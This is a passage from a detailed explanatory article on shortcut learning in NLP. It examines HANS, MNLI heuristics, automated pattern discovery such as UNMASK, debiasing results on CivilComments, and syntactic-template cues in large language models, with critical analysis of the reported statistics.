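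HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, also uses templates. Templates produce monotonous text. HANS, for example, consists of short past-tense sentences about unnamed doctors, lawyers and tourists. MNLI's own exceptions to the rules are quite different. In one, the premise is that top Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options. The hypothesis ends after "exercise", so the word refers to physical activity instead of the use of stock options.

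### The first results

The original study tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT was among the best language models of the time.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
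| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

In half of the pairs, the first sentence entails the second, so a model that always follows the rules scores 50% on HANS. BERT scored about 55% overall, but nearly all of its errors were non-entailed pairs that it labeled as entailed, whereas guessing would have produced errors of both kinds. It misclassified every pair in which only the subject and object swap places, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

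HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, even after McCoy and colleagues dropped the 105 of 200 participants who missed any of ten simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the rules are unlikely to explain their errors.

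BERT's figures come from a single training run, and other runs can give very different results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. It was also fairly stable on five of the six parts of HANS, but on the sixth, the non-entailed overlap pairs, it ranged from 5% to 55%. On the pairs in that part with swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. A small difference between two architectures on the non-entailed overlap pairs may therefore be due to chance. A model's MNLI score also gives little idea of its accuracy on these pairs, and vice versa.

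### Later models

Larger and better-trained models have mostly solved lexical overlap, one of the three parts of HANS. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 language models with up to 13 billion parameters on several NLI datasets. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on their own dataset, the best scores were 98.9% on lexical overlap (T5-11B), 71.2% on constituent (DeBERTa-v3-Large) and 70.3% on subsequence (T5-3B). All three models were trained on SNLI rather than MNLI. The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, since the best scores on the three equal parts average only 80%.

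If half the pairs behind these scores are entailed, as in HANS, a model that always followed the rule would score 50%. A model that scored 70.3% on subsequence pairs and got every entailed one right would get only about 41% of the non-entailed ones right. The same calculation gives about 98% for non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

The choice of training data may matter more than size. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowd workers and a language model wrote together, and report that this model did not break on any part of HANS, meaning that its accuracy did not fall far below the 78.3% it scored on WANLI's own test data. A model could meet this standard and still get many of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

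Gemma 3 1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, scores close to BERT. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives its overall accuracy as 52.3% with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 54.9% after some of the internal components that handle sentence structure were strengthened by half. Without separate figures for the two labels, an overall accuracy near 50% could come from following the rules or from guessing. BERT-base is still used as a baseline, as in *UNMASK* (2026), where automated debiasing raised its overall accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%.

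### Should a competent model pass?

McCoy and colleagues defend tests like HANS on the grounds that test data from the same source as the training set may not show whether a model has learned the task. Whether one sentence entails another depends on what the two mean, not on how often people write such sentences. A person who knows English can tell, without practice on similar pairs, that "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor". HANS uses ordinary words and uses verbs in ways that appear in the training data. On this view, a model that fails HANS has not learned inference, even if no user ever enters a sentence like these.

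One objection to HANS is that MNLI contains almost no pairs where word order changes the label, so a model's failure may reflect a gap in its training data that a few examples could fill. Some HANS sentences are also strange enough to confuse human readers. "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" lacks the comma that most writers would put after "presented". In one experiment, some people who had read a similar sentence, "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", answered that Jerry had played the violin. Several of the subsequence templates produce such sentences, which may be one reason that part is still hard for later models.

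Unfamiliar grammar cannot fully explain the errors, because it should cause them on both labels. BERT was right on all the entailed passives (for example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors") and on none of the non-entailed ones, although the premises have the same form. But a model might rely on word overlap only when it cannot parse a sentence's grammar. HANS would then overestimate how much the model relies on overlap in more familiar text.

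### Training on challenge examples

One way to tell a gap in the data from a weakness in the model is to train the model briefly on challenge examples, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, distinguish three outcomes. If the model does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably can't handle the challenge. If the original score drops, the two datasets conflict, for example because one has a spurious pattern that the other lacks.

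The experiments used five NLI challenge sets other than HANS, and all three outcomes occurred. Two of the sets add a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis, "and true is true" or "and false is not true". After training on 100 such examples, ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy on both sets and still did well on MNLI. Training on misspelled words hardly helped. On a set about numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples recovered all the lost accuracy but substantially reduced accuracy on MNLI.

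ESIM had almost certainly not learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Over a third of the hypotheses in the numerical set contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these are neutral. Three simple rules classified more than 80% of the set correctly. A challenge set can therefore have its own spurious patterns, and a model trained on it may learn those instead of the skill the set is meant to test. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for inferences from tables, where training RoBERTa-large on altered examples raised its score on such examples but lowered its scores on the original tests.

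McCoy and colleagues enlarged the MNLI training set by about 8% with 30,000 new pairs generated from the same 30 templates as HANS. BERT trained on the larger set scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. With the same training, the decomposable attention model (DA), which has no access to word order, got 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right and lost 6 points on MNLI.

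A perfect score after such training may only mean that BERT had memorised the templates. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time testing BERT on six templates left out of the training data. The table gives BERT's accuracy on some of the constructions they left out. Before the extra training, BERT scored at least 99% on the entailed version of each.

| Construction left out | Non-entailed, before | Non-entailed, after | Entailed, after |
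|---|---|---|---|
| phrase like "behind the manager" | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| relative clause ("who the tourists saw") | 18% | 84% | 100% |
| opening adverb ("Probably", "Certainly") | 8% | 84% | 96% |
| clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 43% |
| clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 3% |
| passive | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, BERT learned to tell the two labels apart in constructions it had not trained on, which is real transfer. But in the row for "unless" and "because", BERT now rejected nearly every hypothesis, even the correct "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors". With passives, the researchers left out one label at a time, and BERT gave the withheld pairs the label of the passives it had trained on, so it had learned a new shortcut from the templates.

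Averaged over all 30 templates, accuracy on withheld non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 56%, while accuracy on withheld entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%. The overall gain was therefore about 9 points, much less than one would expect from the jump to 100%. On a test by other researchers that used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

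Training examples that do not come from HANS's templates are a cleaner test. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used hypotheses from MNLI as premises and swapped their subjects and objects to make new hypotheses. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They did not check whether the new sentences sounded natural, and some of the labels were wrong. Even so, adding 1,215 of these pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences did not help.

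The improvement extended to constructions that the added pairs did not contain. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on phrases like "behind the manager". Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MNLI had done little to make it use this information for inference. Passives were again an exception, with accuracy of only 13%, possibly because BERT did not represent them well enough. The swapped pairs also made BERT less accurate on entailed overlap pairs, so some of the gain came from BERT predicting non-entailment more often.

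These experiments support the objection with respect to BERT's abilities, because a few hundred ordinary sentences with swapped nouns could not have taught it English grammar from scratch. But someone who uses a model trained only on MNLI, like the one McCoy and colleagues tested, still gets a model that follows the rule, even if a different training set could have produced a better one.

Whether relying on word overlap matters in practice depends on the text. In MNLI, the overlap rule gives the wrong answer for 261 of 392,702 training pairs, so a model that got every such pair wrong would lose less than 0.1 points of accuracy on similar data. This explains how BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs can vary by 50 points between training runs, or rise to 100% after extra training, while its accuracy on MNLI hardly changes. The overlap rule could cause far more errors in a program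 that checks summaries against their source articles, since a summary reuses many of the article's words even when its facts are wrong.

There is some sign of the same error outside the templates. McCoy, Min and Linzen found 526 MNLI pairs that all 100 of their BERT models mislabelled. In one pair, the premise comes from a story in which a man leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two names.

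## Shortcuts found automatically and checked on the model

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the three rules behind HANS before testing for them, and the search in *HypoNLI* covers only phrases in the hypothesis. A broader search can find patterns that nobody has thought of. But a pattern in the training data shows only that a model could have learned a shortcut. To find out whether it did, researchers must remove the pattern from a text and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* automates both steps. A language model proposes patterns, and tests on edited sentences show which of them a classifier uses. Two earlier methods each automated part of this work.

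### Earlier searches

Many patterns in NLI lie in how the hypothesis changes the premise, for example by turning a man into a woman. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, looked for such changes with a *synchronous grammar*, a set of rules that generates two sentences at once from a single tree. Each leaf of the tree holds a pair of aligned words, such as man/woman, or a word without a partner, such as an adjective that appears only in the hypothesis. A program learned the grammar from about 65,000 SNLI pairs without their labels and worked out the most likely tree for each pair. The researchers then ranked all the subtrees by their mutual information with the label,

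I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) log [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))],

where Z records whether a tree contains the subtree, and the sum runs over both values of Z and all the labels. Unlike pointwise mutual information, this score is low for subtrees that hardly ever occur.

The top subtrees show how SNLI's crowd workers wrote their hypotheses. When the hypothesis replaces the subject with an opposite (man/woman, dog/cat), the label is contradiction in 91% of cases, and for verbs such as standing/sitting, in 93%. When the hypothesis adds an adjective, the label is neutral in 72% of cases. The alignment of the words matters because a simpler search for "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis would also find "A man is feeding ducks" paired with "A man is feeding a human", where the two words refer to different people. Such simpler patterns occurred in more pairs but predicted the label and BERT's errors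 less accurately.

BERT was correct on 99.4% of pairs when a swapped verb pointed to the right label, and on 55.6% when the verb pointed to a wrong one. Judging by the training counts, the second group probably contained only about a dozen pairs, so Friedman and colleagues also edited sentences to create more. For a premise about two black dogs on a beach, they wrote that the dogs are playing with a white ball. "Black" and "white" describe different things here, so the label should be neutral. At least one sentence misled BERT in 71% of 281 such sets of edits, so the error rate per sentence is probably lower.

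Another approach is to compare datasets. The word "terrible" helps a model classify both film and restaurant reviews, but a director's name may help only with film reviews. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, scored words by BERT's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. They kept words that scored high on one dataset and low on another, then replaced each with related words to see whether accuracy changed. Crowd workers judged whether the 50 top-ranked words were shortcuts. For sentences from film reviews, they judged 2% to be shortcuts after the scoring, 4% after the comparison and 32% after the replacements. For reviews of kitchen products, the share rose from 78% after the scoring to 100% after the comparison, and many of the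 shortcuts were brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex.

This comparison works only if the second dataset lacks the pattern. It would probably miss the link between "not" and contradiction, which holds in both SNLI and MNLI. The replacements can also mislead. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" produced the phrase "keep loaf I made fresh" and flipped the prediction, but the broken grammar may have caused the change.

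Hiding the confirmed shortcuts from the model made little difference on reviews, which are natural data. A model trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews, while one trained on film reviews fell from 84.3% to 83.7% on electronics reviews.

### One pattern from proposal to verdict

*UNMASK* writes each pattern as a line of code that is either true or false for a given pair of sentences. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs from MNLI's training data, balanced across the three labels, and showed them to GPT-4o in batches of 40, without the labels. GPT-4o proposed up to five patterns per batch, 625 in all. One of these is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations, such as "not", "never" and "don't". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote code that did not. Removing invalid code and near-duplicates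 left 172 patterns.

A program then counted how often each pattern occurs with each label, first in 70% of the pairs and then in the other 30%. For the negation pattern, the reported ratios imply roughly these counts in the smaller part:

| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| contains a listed negation | 158 | 139 |
| does not | 342 | 861 |

These counts give an odds ratio of 2.86. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. It also had to pass Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Testing 172 patterns against three labels makes 516 tests, and some would pass by chance, so the researchers tightened the threshold to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. Repeating the test on separate pairs further reduces the risk of chance findings.

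They selected ten patterns by a score that combines the odds ratio with two other figures. For negation, these are the share of pairs with negation that are contradictions (53%) and the share of contradictions that contain negation (32%).

The procedure so far describes only the dataset. To study models, the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, three times each. They first checked whether the models predicted contradiction more often for pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions than for pairs without a negation. They did, but sentences with negations may share other features that mislead the models.

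GPT-4o therefore rewrote contradictions so that they no longer contained the pattern but were still contradictions. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without knowing the intended answer. The effect of an edit on the classifier is

Δp = p(contradiction | edited pair) − p(contradiction | original pair).

A model counts as using a pattern if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level. For negation, the average shift over 421 pairs was −7.9 points for BERT, and both models met the criteria. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 28 points, so BERT's prediction probably changed very little on most pairs and a great deal on a few.

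These edits remove a clue that pointed to the right label, whereas HANS contains inputs on which the clue is misleading. A shift of 7.9 points therefore shows that the model uses the pattern, but it doesn't measure how often the pattern leads the model to a wrong answer.

### Which patterns the models used

Of the ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The table lists seven of them, with the average shift for BERT.

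| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| over half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
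| "is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| absolute words in both, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "all", "every" or "always" in premise, "no", "none" or "never" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The ten patterns cover only three kinds of cue. Three measure word overlap, six involve negative or absolute words, and one compares lengths. Researchers had already found all three kinds by hand, which is a good sign for the method but means it found little new in MNLI.

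*UNMASK* treats the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The evidence is weak. BERT's average shift of −7.4 points is close to the −7.9 for negation, but it comes from 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The paper estimates a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. That figure is consistent with a 5% significance level, and at the 1% level that the method requires, the chance would be only about 13%. Almost every instance of this pattern is also an instance of the one in the row above, which BERT did use.

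Even the odds ratio of 10.01 is uncertain. The reported shares imply that only about six of the 1,500 pairs in the smaller part contained the pattern, and five of those were contradictions. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 86.

RoBERTa provides better evidence that a model can make little use of a pattern that correlates with a label. For the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, RoBERTa's average shift was less than 3 points in all three training runs, and in the run with detailed figures it was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.91). BERT, trained on the same data, shifted by 6.8 points. The odds ratio of 5.39 cannot show this difference because it is calculated from the dataset and is the same for both models.

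### What else an edit changes

Each edit is supposed to remove the pattern and leave everything else unchanged, which is often impossible. To make two sentences share at most two words, GPT-4o has to rewrite much of the pair, because even "the" and "of" count towards the limit. The new pair may be a harder inference, so some of the 15-point drop for this pattern could come from the difficulty of matching paraphrases.

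The edits also tend to remove several patterns at once. In the paper's example, the premise mentions Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal built as pagodas, and the hypothesis says that no such temples exist because "no one knows this construction style". One rewrite removes four of the ten patterns, so the shift cannot be attributed to any one of them. The shift measured for a single pattern is at best an upper limit on that pattern's effect.

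The same example shows an error in the opposite direction. The new hypothesis says the temples "cannot use the pagoda form", but "cannot" is not on the list of 21 negations, so the code counts the negation as removed. GPT-4o's instructions forbid swapping in unlisted synonyms, but the automatic checks did not catch this one. If many edits are like this, the average of −7.9 points understates how much BERT relies on negation. The list also lacks "nobody", one of the giveaway words that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI.

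An edit can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label had changed in five of the 50 NLI edits and one of the 50 edits of online comments. The 10% failure rate for NLI is large compared with the effects in question. If a tenth of the edited pairs were no longer contradictions and the model's predictions reflected this, its average probability of contradiction could fall by up to 10 percentage points without any shortcut. The true contribution is probably much smaller, because all five NLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But the reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, which is too few to rule out a problem with a particular pattern.

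The search can find only patterns that a line of code can express, such as words, lengths, counts and overlap. It cannot find patterns in tone, topic or plausibility. In one part of RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers with the preferred ones marked, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. That part may contain no shortcuts, or it may contain shortcuts that this kind of code cannot express.

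The code can also differ from its description. One pattern for film reviews is described as requiring the word "favorite" near a negation, but the code accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside "know", so nearly any long review that contains "favorite" will match.

### When a correlated word is spurious at all

For sentiment, by contrast, BERT used none of the patterns tested. The procedure selected ten patterns from SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and ten from IMDB, which contains whole reviews. Nearly all were lists of words such as "terrible" or "excellent", and the average odds ratio was about 5 in both datasets. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and the average shift was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

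All 20 patterns are spurious by the definition of Gardner and colleagues, who describe language understanding as a *competency problem*, a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two equally common labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Suppose, for example, that a set of reviews consists of four equally common kinds: "amazing" (positive), "not amazing" (negative), "not bad" (positive) and "bad" (negative). Half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, and so are half of those with "not". Neither word helps on its own, although the combination determines the label. A model that does well on such data must have learned how words combine.

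In real reviews, though, people write "amazing" mostly when they mean it. Gardner and colleagues answer that this reflects how often people use the word, which is different from how language expresses sentiment. But they allow an exception in another task, deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the noun or the verb. In "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti", while in "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to "ate". When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. Gardner and colleagues do not call this correlation an artifact, because English allows hardly any other reading. So even on their account, a strong correlation can be legitimate, and recognising when requires knowledge of English.

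Eisenstein generalises this point, replying that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task. Friedman and colleagues similarly leave the decision to whoever uses their method. Their IMDB results show why a rule for this would be hard to write. Reviews containing names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll are 95.5% negative, and those containing ratings such as "4 / 10" are 96.8% negative. Mentioning one of these people does not make a review negative, whereas a rating does state the reviewer's verdict. Even so, a model that read only the ratings would be useless for reviews without them.

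In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) train a classifier to separate spurious words, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews, from words that express sentiment. The training examples still rely on human judgement.

*UNMASK* offers the edits as a way to settle such cases. It argues that a test for shortcuts should find none in words like "terrible", because people use them to express negative opinions. But the test would also find none if the model merely counted negative words. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so other negative expressions must remain or replace it. IMDB reviews average 231 words and usually contain several. A model that understands the review and a model that counts words would then both give the same answer as before. To tell them apart, researchers would need reviews where the word appears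 with the opposite label, as in "not terrible at all".

The method counts insults as a shortcut and negative adjectives as harmless, although insults are to toxicity roughly what "terrible" is to a bad review. The researchers tested insults on CivilComments, a collection of comments that readers posted on news sites and that crowd workers rated as toxic or not. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest shift of all the patterns. This may be because comments are short and contain fewer other clues, or because an edited comment is milder even if it is still toxic. In either case, the result does not show that insults are a spurious sign of toxicity.

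Retraining is a more practical test. When the researchers trained BERT on IMDB to rely less on the eight sentiment patterns, its accuracy on IMDB hardly changed (92.1% before, 91.9% after). On other natural data, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.7% for Yelp reviews and from 79.0% to 75.3% for tweets, but rose from 87.8% to 89.0% for SST-2. These results, from a single training run, are no reason to treat sentiment words as shortcuts if the aim is to classify reviews and tweets. Gardner and colleagues also concede that such words are useful for that purpose.

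### Gains on HANS

The code for a pattern can also sort the training data with no extra work. For each pattern that a model used, the researchers grouped examples by label and by whether the pattern was present. They then compared several training methods that use these groups to weaken the shortcut. On NLI, the best was a product of experts, in which BERT learns less from examples that a simple model can already label from the patterns alone. Rare combinations of label and pattern, such as a negation in an entailed hypothesis, received extra weight.

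This training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. The improvement came from the non-entailed pairs, where accuracy rose from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 1% to 19% for subsequences and from 5% to 35% for constituents. *UNMASK* reports that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97%, but its other figures imply that it fell from about 99% to 93%, which would mean that BERT also mislabeled more entailed pairs as non-entailed.

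Much of the gain did not depend on finding the right patterns. The researchers trained BERT once with a plain product of experts, using only ten individual words with high pointwise mutual information. Individual words cannot express overlap between two sentences, yet BERT still reached 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.8% for the automatically found patterns. The 63.8% figure is an average over three runs, in which accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs ranged from 37% to 75%.

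Results outside HANS showed little sign of improvement. Accuracy on SNLI was 80.1% before and 80.0% after. On the deliberately difficult ANLI, BERT with the plain product of experts scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% in the dataset's three rounds, where random guessing would give about 33%. RoBERTa also did no better than guessing, at 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8%.

The researchers also tried the NLI models on natural text. An NLI model can classify a text without further training if it takes the text as the premise and a statement about the text's sentiment or topic as the hypothesis. With the method that did best on HANS, BERT went from 81.2% to 81.4% on sentences from film reviews and from 66.8% to 61.1% on news articles. The drop on news articles is within the variation between training runs, but neither result suggests that a higher HANS score made the model better on real text.

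### Gains on real comments

A toxic comment detector can fail on comments about particular groups of people even if its overall accuracy is high. CivilComments therefore records which of eight identities a comment mentions, including Christian, Muslim, Black and LGBTQ. Pairing each identity with each label (toxic or non-toxic) gives 16 groups, and the *worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

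The search selected ten patterns, six of which contain words for these identities. Those six covered all eight identities except male and female, although the code had no access to the identity annotations. The other four patterns included insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". The researchers then retrained only BERT's final layer, on data in which the groups formed by each pattern and label were equal in size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%. An earlier study using hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

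Retraining may have helped by weakening a shortcut in which the detector treated identity words as a sign of toxicity, or simply by balancing the labels. The shortcut would mainly cause the detector to flag harmless comments as toxic, but the untreated model's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, which it too often classified as harmless. Since most comments are harmless, a detector can do well on average by favouring the label "not toxic". Retraining on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments would correct this bias whichever patterns defined the groups. A comparison with data balanced by label alone would separate the two explanations, but *UNMASK* does not include one.

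Other results in the paper suggest that the identity patterns explain only part of the gain. The same retraining with a list of ten single-word insults raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, although the result varied greatly between runs. Using individual words that had passed the same statistical tests as the patterns raised it to 68.2%. With a product of experts, the insults reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the full set of patterns.

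In that last experiment, the full set of patterns raised accuracy on the worst group by 7 points, while the average over all 16 groups stayed at 77.6–77.7%. Compared with training on the simpler word lists, it made the model more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities and less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Someone who runs a comment section may well want that trade-off, but it depends on which errors matter most to them, and a single robustness score doesn't show the trade-off.

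It would be easy to conclude that debiasing helped on natural data and failed to help beyond HANS in NLI. However, the two results use different measures. SNLI's 80% is an average over all items, while the CivilComments result is for the worst group. The paper also reports worst-group accuracy for MNLI, where the groups depend on the label and on whether the pair contains a negation. With the same measures side by side, the two tasks look much more alike:

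| BERT | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | All items, before | All items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 62.1% | 73.2% | 84.6% | at least 83.4% |
| CivilComments | 59.0% | 71.8% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

The worst group in MNLI is 87 neutral pairs with a negation. An 11-point improvement there is about ten pairs, too few to noticeably change the average over almost 10,000. A similar improvement on SNLI could also be invisible in its average.

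*UNMASK* gives the MNLI result less weight because negation both defines the groups and is one of the patterns targeted in training. The same objection applies to CivilComments, where identity words define the groups and are among the targeted patterns. HANS partly avoids this overlap because its constructions differ from anything in the training data, but they are also unlike most of what people write.

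The CivilComments gain is still more relevant to practical use than the HANS gain. People write comments about religion, race and sexuality, and a detector that works badly on those comments harms identifiable people. But the test comments come from the same collection as the training comments, so the result does not show how the detector would do on another website. The retrained detector would also make about 160 more mistakes than the original on 10,000 comments like those in the test.

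## Sentence structure as a cue in large language models

Most of the tests so far examined classifiers such as BERT, each trained for one task on one dataset. A large language model handles many tasks and must infer from the user's words which one to do. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models identify the subject of a request partly by its grammatical form. If many questions about countries in the training data are structured like "Where is Paris located?", a model might treat any question with that structure as a question about countries.

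### Extracting templates

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a collection of texts. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) extracts templates with standard software that tags every word with its part of speech, counts all runs of four to eight tags and keeps the 100 most frequent. For example, the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", although the two phrases share only the word "a".

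Language models often repeat templates, which are sequences of part-of-speech tags. When OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, summarised film reviews, 97% of its summaries contained at least one common six-tag template. About 76% of the templates in model-written text also occurred in the training data, compared with 35% of the templates in human-written text. So models learn templates, but these figures do not show that models use templates to decide on an answer.

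A template *t* could serve as a shortcut to a subject area *d* if it is much more common there than overall, so that p(t|d) is much larger than p(t). The template and the subject area then have high pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words in SNLI.

### Five versions of a question

To separate form from meaning, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote each prompt in five versions:

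| Version | Example | Keeps the template | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes |
| synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes |
| antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no |
| disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no |
| paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes |

A model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". This example alone is weak evidence that the model relied on sentence structure, because "Paris" is the only informative word in the question, and a model that merely associates Paris with France would give the same answer.

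The researchers therefore combined each fact with templates from other subject areas too. They call a template *in-domain* if it comes from the fact's own area and *cross-domain* otherwise. A model that had memorised the pair Paris and France should do well with every template. A model that relied on structure should do well on all the in-domain versions that keep the template, even the nonsense, and much worse on the cross-domain ones. A model that understood the question should do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions, both in-domain and cross-domain, and poorly on the other two versions.

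### One template per relation

In the controlled experiment, the researchers decided which templates the models saw. They took facts from Wikipedia, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, country, France. The 17 relations concerned places, people, organisations and creative works, and each had a single template. For the country relation, the sentence was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such sentences and then asked them to supply the object. The version with 7 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, gave these results:

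| Version | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 92% | 51% |
| synonym | 91% | 43% |
| antonym | 90% | 49% |
| disfluent | 22% | 27% |
| paraphrase | 75% | 63% |

Accuracy on exact prompts fell by 41 points when the template came from another relation. Larger models did no better. Accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the smallest model and from 94% to 40% for the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. Versions without instruction training showed similar drops.

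The models had clearly learned to connect the form of a sentence with a relation, but this connection was probably not spurious. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that a phrase like "located in" would not give away the relation, which left the template as the only part of the sentence that indicated which fact to supply. The training set had about two facts per subject, so a model that ignored the template would often have had no way to choose between them.

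For the same reason, a cross-domain prompt does not have one clear answer. In two examples, the model gave a reasonable completion of a vague sentence but was marked wrong. When it had to complete the statement that the United Kingdom "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something, it answered "England", but the stored fact was the capital, London. When it had to name Catalonia's "corresponding" something, it answered "province", but the expected answer was Spain.

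The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use structure when nothing else identifies the relation. Researchers could test whether it relies more on structure than on meaning by training it on sentences that name the relation in words and also use a different structure for each relation. They could then put the words for one relation into the structure of another and check which relation the model's answer matches.

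The results for the antonym and disfluent versions are also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues take the high scores on antonym prompts as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But in the antonym version for countries, Paris "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its object. Lacking a detachment means, if anything, being attached, so "France" is still a sensible answer.

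The disfluent version has the same sequence of tags, but the model's accuracy on it is only 22%. If the tags were enough to trigger the answer, accuracy should have been much closer to 90%. The model may instead have relied on small familiar words. The synonym and antonym versions for countries both keep "is", "to" and "a", whereas the disfluent one ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under") keeps only "to". In the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but in this experiment the 13-billion-parameter model did so 13% of the time.

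### Tests of existing models

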